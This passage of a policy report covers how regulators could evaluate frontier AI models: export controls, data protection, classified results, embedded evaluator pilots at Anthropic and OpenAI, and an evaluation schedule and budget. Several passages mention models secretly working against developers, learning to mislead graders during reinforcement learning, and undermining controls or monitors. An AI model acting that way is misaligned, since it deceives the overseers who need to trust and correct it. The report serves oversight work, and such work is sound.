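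### What a foreign regulator may see now

Whether something is an export and whether it needs a licence are separate questions. Many exports to Europe don't need one.

| What the foreign regulator receives | Is it an export? | Does it need a licence? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answers through an API | Disputed | Generally no, now that Commerce has withdrawn the directive |
| Log-probabilities, activations or gradients | Untested | Probably not for the EU or UK |
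| Weights or source code | Probably yes | Probably not for the EU or UK, unless another control or a new letter applies |
| Answers containing controlled military or dual-use information | Probably yes | Often yes |

The third row changed in late 2026. A January 2025 rule had created a control on the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (Faegre Drinker, 2025), but the government never enforced it. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that a new rule removed the control on 19 November. The control list now has no specific entry for model weights, so Anthropic or OpenAI could probably send theirs to Brussels without a licence, though a lawyer would check every other control first.

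The new November rule made the law on remote access less certain. Commerce had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software without receiving the technology or source code was not an export. It had also said that the export rules did not cover renting out computing power. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the November rule as a significant exception to that guidance, because it restricts data centres that provide large amounts of computing to Chinese companies. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give Commerce clear power over remote access, has not become law.

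The rule shows that Commerce now believes it can regulate remote use, although the rule covers chips rather than models and is not aimed at European regulators. It also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore unless the recipient is American-owned. Singapore's AI safety institute might therefore need a licence to buy advanced chips for hosting a model, even if it could receive the model's weights without one.

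The export rules in the last row of the table can affect any test of dangerous abilities. Just Security warns that frontier models can probably generate technical information that these rules control, such as code for missile guidance. A transcript of a successful test could then need a licence even though access to the model did not. In biology, a similar problem can arise before testing starts. Lawfare reports that sharing some biological information with foreign experts can be a deemed export, and that approval can take a month or more. Many evaluations are shorter than that, so the developer and regulator should apply before they agree a timetable.

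An enclave could help, since the regulator's staff would see scores and not the technology that produced them. US rules already exempt some encrypted transfers from the definition of an export. It is unclear whether that exemption covers weights that an enclave in Europe decrypts and runs, so the developer should get written advice from the Commerce Department first.

### A collision between EU and US law

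Suppose the Commission requires access to the model in the example, and the Commerce Department then forbids the developer to give it to foreigners. The developer risks a large fine if it refuses the Commission, but its executives risk up to 20 years in prison if they wilfully violate export controls, so an American company would almost certainly follow the Commerce Department's order.

There was no formal conflict in June because the AI Office could not yet demand access. The Commission instead said that emergency measures must not discriminate against partners, as Techzine's *EU investigates control directive of Anthropic AI models* reported. A similar letter today could block an evaluation.

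EU law doesn't clearly excuse a company that fails to meet an EU demand because another country's law forbids it. In *Wood Pulp* (1988), American exporters argued that the EU should not punish conduct that US law allowed. The Court of Justice saw no real conflict, since US law permitted the conduct but did not require it. The Court did not decide what should happen when one country forbids what the other demands. The Commission could take such a conflict into account when setting a fine. If it had legal grounds, it could also restrict the model in Europe, and the developer would lose its European customers even though it had avoided prosecution by obeying the other country's law.

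An American ban might give a developer a convenient reason to refuse access. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* says that AI companies are reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator. The Commission should therefore ask for proof of the ban and for evidence that the developer has applied for a licence. The developer may be unable to show the Commission a confidential letter, but it could ask the US Commerce Department to confirm the restriction directly.

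The two governments could prevent most of this with a standing licence for named inspectors from allied regulators. Commerce issued its trusted-partner exemption only two weeks after the original directive, so such a licence is practical. It would still depend on American goodwill. An informal White House request, like the one that reportedly kept new models from AISI in September, would bypass it without any export order.

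### Personal data

Training sets contain names, opinions and private details that developers collected from the internet. Conversation logs can be more sensitive, because users tell models about their health or their employers. A developer could object that showing either to a regulator would violate people's privacy.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets a company disclose personal data when EU law requires it, and a valid access decision under the AI Act can create that requirement. The GDPR therefore doesn't support a blanket refusal. A developer that helps AISI voluntarily is under no such requirement, so it needs another legal basis, such as a legitimate interest that outweighs the users' interests. The Commission follows a separate data protection law for EU institutions, which has similar duties to collect little personal data, keep it safe and delete it.

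The regulator often needs very little of this data. To find out whether customers have used the model to write exploits, it could run a classifier over 10 million conversations on the developer's servers and read only 200 of the flagged conversations, with names removed. In 2025, the Court of Justice held in *EDPS v SRB* that data with the names replaced by codes isn't always personal data for a recipient who can't identify the people. Free text is a hard case because a user who describes an unusual illness and a small employer may be easy to recognise without a name. The regulator should also search training sets where they are stored and copy only the passages it needs as evidence.

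It is less clear whether a model's weights contain personal data. In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, concluded that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. A model is anonymous only if the chance of extracting people's data, either directly from the model or by querying it, is insignificant. In judging this, regulators must consider every method that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

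Deeper access adds to those methods. A model that reveals no one's address through a filtered product might reveal one when an evaluator removes the filters or attacks the weights. The Commission should therefore treat a copy of the weights as personal data unless the developer has good evidence to the contrary. Hamburg's data protection authority, however, had argued earlier in 2024 that language models do not store personal data. The Board's opinion carries more weight across Europe, but it requires case-by-case decisions and doesn't bind the courts. This uncertainty affects how the regulator must look after the weights more than whether it may inspect them.

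### Classified and weapons-related results

Some test results are too dangerous to put in an ordinary report. If the model exploits one of the 100 unrepaired flaws, the transcript contains instructions for an attack. The US government can classify information that it owns, produces or controls, so it could classify CAISI's test questions and results. It couldn't classify the developer's whole model just because CAISI had tested it.

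The Atomic Energy Act sets a stricter rule for nuclear weapons, under which information about their design can be "restricted data" as soon as it exists, no matter who creates it. On that reading, a model could produce classified information on an unapproved computer, and the testers would then have to isolate the machine and call in specialists. An agency should therefore run nuclear tests only on approved computers, with cleared staff, and agree beforehand who will stop a run if an answer reveals too much.

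Secrecy can be unfair to the developer. If a government reports that the model failed but won't say how, the developer can neither fix the fault nor dispute the finding. One solution is to show the details to a few of the developer's employees who have security clearance, and give everyone else an unclassified summary. For the exploit, the summary might include the type of flaw and the safeguard that failed, but not the code or the target.

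In *ZZ* (2013), an immigration case, the Court of Justice held that a person must be told at least the essence of the reasons for a decision against them, even when national security prevents full disclosure. A developer would probably have a similar claim if the Commission restricted its model on the basis of secret evidence. The Commission has rules for classified information, and its staff need clearance for the higher levels, but the AI Act has no rules on how to use such material to prove a case against a provider.

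### Regulators that already inspect secret systems

Bank supervisors regularly inspect mathematical models that banks prefer to keep private. Large European banks use internal models to estimate how much they could lose on loans, and therefore how much capital they must hold. A bank benefits if its model makes its loans look safe, because it can then hold less capital. Between 2016 and 2021, the European Central Bank carried out 200 on-site investigations of these models at 65 banks. It found thousands of shortcomings and made banks correct them, without publishing the models.

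American bank supervisors have stronger secrecy rules than CAISI does. A supervisor owns its confidential findings, so a bank can't publish the favourable parts. The Freedom of Information Act also specifically exempts bank examination reports. Congress could copy both rules for AI testing, although copying them in full would make it even harder for the public to learn that a model had failed.

Bank supervision is only partly comparable to inspecting AI models. A bank needs a licence to operate, so it has more to lose than an AI developer by refusing an inspector. Bank supervisors can later check a model's forecasts against actual loan defaults, whereas an AI regulator may be looking for a single exploit that has never been used. A stolen loan model would reveal some commercial information, but a stolen AI model could be used to attack thousands of computers.

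The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, is a closer match because the Commission enforces it against large technology companies. In January 2025, the Commission told the social network X to provide internal documents about how its algorithm recommends posts and access to certain commercial APIs. The Commission could require this even though the algorithm was secret and commercially valuable.

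Article 69 of the Digital Services Act goes further than the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models by letting the Commission's inspectors enter a platform's premises, copy records and demand explanations of its algorithms. Adding this power to the AI Act would make it harder for a developer to refuse access and pay a fine instead. It would still not let European inspectors enter a data centre in Texas. At a developer's office in Dublin, they could demand whatever the staff there can access, but a company that expected an inspection could make sure that this didn't include the model's weights.

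## Who does the work, how long it takes and what it costs

The evaluation in the example needs people who can write exploit tasks, keep a trillion-parameter model running, train probes, secure the environment and defend the finding against the developer's lawyers. A regulator can employ these people or appoint outside experts for a single case. It can also use embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working inside the developer with access close to an employee's.

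| | Government specialists | Experts the regulator appoints | Embedded evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses them | The regulator | The regulator | So far, the developer |
| What they add | Security clearance, secret tests, experience with several developers' models | Rare skills for a few weeks | Knowledge of how the developer works |
| How soon they can start | At once, unless another case occupies them | After checks on their interests and security | They are already on site |
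| What goes wrong | The regulator can't recruit enough of them | They have worked for the developer or its rivals | The developer narrows or ends the arrangement |

Government specialists are the best choice for running the environment and writing the tests, because both have to outlast any one case. Budgets limit how many a government can employ. If one specialist costs $330,000 a year, including pension, office and equipment, CAISI's $10 million budget would pay for 30 people and leave almost nothing for computing. AISI's budget would pay for about 240. Developers compete for the same people and can offer them shares, which civil-service pay can't match.

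Appointed experts can fill gaps once they have passed the Commission's checks on independence and security. They suit tasks that last a few weeks, such as training a verbaliser, but are less suitable for running the endpoint because they take what they learn about it with them when they leave.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model come too late. A misaligned model could cause harm inside the company long before release, and many risks depend on the company's monitors and procedures as much as on the model. A regulator that orders access after release has the same problem. The problem matters less for the claim in the example, which is about what a finished model can do.

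Anthropic and OpenAI both promised embedded evaluators in September 2026. At the end of that month they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. The companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, but the Accord is voluntary and one page long. It has no rules on how the reviews should work, according to a Reuters report carried by The Indian Express, so each company has written its own.

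### METR at Anthropic

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun receiving "employee-like access". CNA reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture remain off limits.

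Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about Anthropic's risks, incidents or practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can question publicly as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment.

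METR has the highest of three tiers of access that Anthropic is developing:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Narrow investigations | Anthropic must approve it |
| 2 | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact, and the evaluator can dispute this publicly |
| 3 | Employee-like | Similar to tier 2 |

SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic may then give SecureBio more rights. Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, is also due to run evaluations and adversarial tests.

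The ban on architecture information probably rules out much of the internal inspection described earlier, unless METR works through tools that hide the model's dimensions. Anyone who can read raw activations at every layer learns how many layers the model has and how wide it is. METR may therefore be able to read Anthropic's internal discussions of a model but not train a probe on it. A regulator that copied these terms could lack access it needs.

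### OpenAI's four assessors

A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with four organisations.

| Assessor | Task | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, who can interview only staff OpenAI has authorised |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and test its monitors | Narrower than METR's own proposal for such an assessment |
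| Transluce | Review OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with no publication of results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Analyse models' internals during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its answers. It is an obvious place to look for the origins of deception, because a model may be rewarded for misleading whoever grades it.

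Apollo's team can see relevant code and datasets, as well as training results with the available reasoning and rewards. It can also query intermediate versions of a model. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that this access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible or would create a security risk or threaten its intellectual property, but not merely because the information is unfavourable.

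Apollo can publish what an OpenAI employee tells it in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right to explain its limits "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential to the deal.

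Transluce, a non-profit research lab, published the terms of its access to OpenAI's models in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. From early December, its staff have access to a handful of models, including at least one that only OpenAI uses. They can read raw chains of thought, selected alignment tests, and many transcripts from earlier training and test runs. OpenAI approves each member of the team and decides on requests for further access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce can take disputes to the OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee, which will also receive the full, unredacted report.

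Goodfire's work comes closest to the white-box inspection a regulator might want, but it is also the least like an independent audit. OpenAI's researchers will use its findings to improve their models, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The work may still make the models safer, but a regulator couldn't treat it as an outside check.

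### The gap between the pledge and the pilots

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access". Transluce says its access is not comparable. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She values these conversations because employees can point out what an evaluator has missed.

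According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. These points are fair for a pilot, but OpenAI still isn't offering what Altman promised. Mowshowitz welcomes the voluntary programme but reaches the same conclusion.

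The disagreement became public in early December. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the whole scope of the evaluation as part of one model's training. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said Meinke had misrepresented the initial access OpenAI planned to give. According to Chen, the evaluators have access to the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far, as well as transcripts, monitors and staff, and Apollo can ask for more. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), which relays TechCrunch's reporting, notes that neither side has named a request that OpenAI refused.

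The two accounts may be compatible. Access to one very large training run is substantial and could show whether training rewarded deception. But Apollo also wants to find out whether models tried to undermine their controls during internal use, which a training run can't show. Nightingale expects Apollo to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion. Whether that happens depends largely on what OpenAI provides in the later stage of the pilot.

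### Who controls the published report

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later. But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies were seeking strict control over publication as late as 5 October. One of the two people said Anthropic's position had softened in some of its talks by 8 October.

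The companies worried that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the embedded teams and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. Another person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that the information needed to judge a model's risk can overlap with what the companies consider crucial intellectual property. Details of how a developer trained its model are one example.

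Anthropic told Reuters that the report did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking to approve the full text of reports. It redacts confidential information, and evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

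OpenAI's answer marks a change from its earlier contracts. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reproduced terms that required assessors to get written approval before publishing anything and treated the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. As recently as June 2026, METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. A developer can justify a security review before publication, but requiring its communications staff to approve findings is much harder to justify.

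A developer can influence a report without cutting anything. After METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack, they changed their report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. They said OpenAI's redactions had otherwise removed nothing important to their conclusions, and they stood by their findings. But they also said they had worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this had affected how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. A regulator that can return without an invitation has less reason to worry about this.

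More than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter in September calling for evaluators to have independent control of their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's own principles, published the same month, allow time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. A short delay is sensible when the report describes a security flaw that attackers could use. But without a fixed limit, the developer could postpone any embarrassing finding until after a launch.

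### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Embedded evaluators depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. Around the end of September, OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outsiders investigating the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni said he had also worked on that investigation.

On 1 October, OpenAI said the three safety researchers it had fired had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures. Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026) reports that the allegations included sharing confidential material with an outside AI safety organisation. In a second statement on 9 October, OpenAI said its investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the three had described. According to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach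 of trust’*, the company denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns and said it remained committed to embedded assessors.

KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the three former employees call the reasons a pretext and allege that OpenAI punished them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers. Balesni said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He denies sharing any of the company's intellectual property. The three also warned that their dismissal was making former colleagues afraid to speak.

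OpenAI hasn't published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. Either way, an engineer who saw this happen might hesitate to tell an evaluator about an awkward test result. The EU's AI Act extends EU whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of the Act, but it is unclear how much this would help an engineer in San Francisco. A regulator should therefore interview employees without a manager present and avoid identifying them in its report. It should also look for records that support what employees say, so that no finding depends on one person.

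### What a regulator could copy

Several of these terms would work well for a regulator. Company laptops and desks would let the regulator's staff use the developer's internal tools without moving secrets. Transluce's plan to publish refused requests would discourage a developer from refusing without a good reason. METR's right to dispute redactions would be useful to an agency such as CAISI, which tests by agreement. Sending the regulator's unredacted report to the developer's board would make it harder for managers to claim later that nobody warned them.

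A regulator shouldn't let the developer control the assessors. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that in many cases OpenAI approves each team member and chooses which employees they meet. In the example, that would let the company whose claim is in doubt select the people who check it. An agency that relies on voluntary access may have to accept some of this control, but the Commission chooses its own staff and experts, and the developer can object only to outside experts.

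Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the permanent inspectors whom regulators place in large banks. The office arrangements are similar, but a bank supervisor chooses its own inspectors and the bank can't make them leave. METR also can't fine Anthropic, which may help it, because employees probably speak more freely to a non-profit than to an official who could penalise their employer. A regulator may therefore never get the same informal help.

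The two approaches can support each other. Suppose an embedded team reports that the developer's tests used a token budget too small for writing exploits, but that the team couldn't investigate further. The regulator would then know where to look and have a stronger case for demanding access. A favourable report would be weaker evidence, particularly if the team said the developer had refused some of its requests.

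### How long evaluators have had

| Assessment | Time |
|---|---|
| AISI and Apollo Research on Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | Under a week |
| METR and Redwood Research on the Hugging Face attack (2026) | Six days, over three visits |
| METR on agents inside four developers (2026) | An assessment window of four weeks |
| American preview before release | Up to 30 days |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks |
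| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Four months |

Charnock and colleagues call for 20 business days even at their lowest access level. They argue that a longer evaluation gives evaluators time to design tests for the particular model, fix faults and run the tests again. This can prevent false alarms as well as missed dangers. However, the developer has to assign staff to supervise the work and may have to delay a release.

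The Hugging Face investigation shows that a short visit can leave researchers with an incomplete record. OpenAI initially planned for the researchers to be on site for two days. The researchers noticed gaps in the data and returned twice, and they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. Even with the extra visits, they had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers, said the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing important details.

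A deadline limits internal inspection more than it limits inference tests, because each step of an inspection depends on the one before. In the example, the regulator has to check its probe before using the result to plan the steering, and it may have to collect new activations if either stage gives an odd result. More accelerators would speed up each step, but people would still have to interpret its result before choosing the next step.

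A regulator with five working days would do better to run its best exploit tasks on a helpful-only model than to study activations. Activations would be worth having only if the endpoint and the probes were ready on the first day.

### A schedule for one evaluation

The example schedule below is for the assumed trillion-parameter model and six technical staff. In this example, the regulator already has its 500 tasks, it tests on the developer's premises, it borrows the developer's sparse autoencoder or verbaliser, and nobody goes to court.

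| Stage | Working days | Regulator's staff | Person-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setup: accounts, endpoint, security, terms | 20 | 6 | 120 |
| Acceptance test | 10 | 6 | 60 |
| Inference tests | 15 | 6 | 90 |
| Internal inspection | 25 | 6 | 150 |
| Analysis and report | 20 | 6 | 120 |
| Developer's reply | 15 | 2 | 30 |
| **Total** | **105** | | **570** |

This comes to 21 weeks. The inference tests consist of 3,000 long runs for each of the four combinations of model version and filters. At 5,000 tokens a second, they would take 133 hours, or less than six days. The rest of the three weeks is for reading failed runs, improving the prompts and repeating tests that went wrong.

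Internal inspection gets the most time because nobody can plan all of it in advance. It includes probes, steering and LoRA fine-tuning, followed by a week of full fine-tuning if the earlier results are unclear. The developer then has 15 working days to reply, which equals 21 calendar days, the minimum the Commission must allow before imposing a fine.

An American agency with a 30-day preview would run out of time around the end of setup. A permanent environment at each large developer would help more than any other change. If it cut setup to five days and acceptance to three, the whole evaluation would take 83 working days, and an agency with 20 days could finish a reasonable set of inference tests. If the developers' proposed ban on working at two companies at once applied to government staff, a regulator might need a separate team for every developer.

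### What it would cost

The budget uses these assumptions:

- A day of a regulator's specialist costs $1,500, which is $330,000 over a year of 220 working days.
- A day of a developer's engineer costs $3,000. Two engineers support the evaluation for the first 70 working days, and four people spend 15 days on the reply.
- An hour on one accelerator costs $5. This is a round number for the calculation, not a market quotation.
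- The model occupies 32 accelerators with 183 GB of memory each, day and night, for the ten weeks from acceptance to the end of the inspection. This should be enough to provide 5,000 tokens a second.
- Full fine-tuning takes another 128 accelerators for one week.
- Independent specialists charge $150,000 to attack the environment and report its weaknesses, and travel costs $60,000.

| Item | Quantity | Cost |
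|---|---|---|
| Regulator's staff | 570 person-days | $855,000 |
| Developer's staff | 200 person-days | $600,000 |
| Accelerators for tests and inspection | 53,760 hours | $269,000 |
| Accelerators for full fine-tuning | 21,504 hours | $108,000 |
| Independent security test | | $150,000 |
| Travel | | $60,000 |
| **Total** | | **$2.04 million** |

Staff account for 71% of the total cost and accelerators for 18%. Staff would remain the larger expense unless the price of computing rose to about $19 an hour. At $10 an hour, the accelerators would cost about $753,000, roughly half as much as the staff.

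The accelerators are also idle most of the time. The 12,000 long runs need only about 4,300 accelerator-hours, worth $21,000, but the regulator pays for 53,760 because the model has to stay loaded while people decide what to try next. A developer that hosts the evaluation could use the machines for other work when they are idle, for example at night.

The budget leaves out the cost of writing the tests. If each of the 500 exploit tasks takes one specialist a day to write and check, a new set costs $750,000, nearly as much as the regulator's staff cost for the whole evaluation. The regulator can spread this cost over several evaluations, but only while the tasks stay secret. If they leak, replacing them could cost more than all the accelerators.

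Training a verbaliser, an interpretability tool, for the trillion-parameter model would add an estimated 21,000 accelerator-hours, or $107,000, plus specialists' time. This estimate is scaled up from the figures for Gemma-3-27B and assumes that the training cost rises in proportion to the model's size.

A regulator could save money by checking the developer's most expensive experiments instead of repeating them. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI fine-tuned it to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it. OpenAI then asked outside assessors to review the method and results over several weeks, because few organisations could have repeated the work. The assessors found gaps, and OpenAI changed its method. The regulator in the example could likewise review the developer's full fine-tuning and avoid the $108,000. It would then rely on data the developer had produced,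 so it should choose some of the training examples itself and watch at least one run.

### Who might pay

The Implementing Regulation does not specify how the regulator and the developer should divide the costs. The obvious split is for each side to pay its own staff and for the developer to provide the accelerators. The regulator's share would then be about $1.07 million, including the security test and travel. CAISI's entire budget would cover nine such evaluations a year. Completing all nine would take about four teams of six, since each team could finish at most two or three a year.

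This split gives the developer a reason to be efficient, since the developer pays when its own engineers are slow. It also gives the regulator a reason to ask for too much computing, because the regulator doesn't pay for it. An access decision could include a budget of accelerator-hours, which the Commission could exceed only if it gave reasons.

OpenAI offers to compensate all its outside assessors, through direct payment or credit for using its models, and says payment never depends on the result. Some assessors decline payment. METR takes none for its assessments but accepts access and tokens from the companies, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Transluce also takes no fee for its pilot, and OpenAI covers the computing. Refusing a fee removes an obvious conflict of interest, but the evaluator still depends on the developer for access to the next model.

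A regulator could avoid that dependence by charging all large developers an annual levy, whether or not it evaluates them that year. In Europe, banks already pay the European Central Bank for supervision, and very large online platforms pay the Commission under the Digital Services Act. If five developers each paid $4 million a year, the $20 million would be twice CAISI's present budget. The fee shouldn't depend on what the regulator finds, and developers shouldn't be able to withhold it during a dispute. The AI Act doesn't impose such a levy on providers of general-purpose models, so for now European taxpayers would have to cover the Commission's share.
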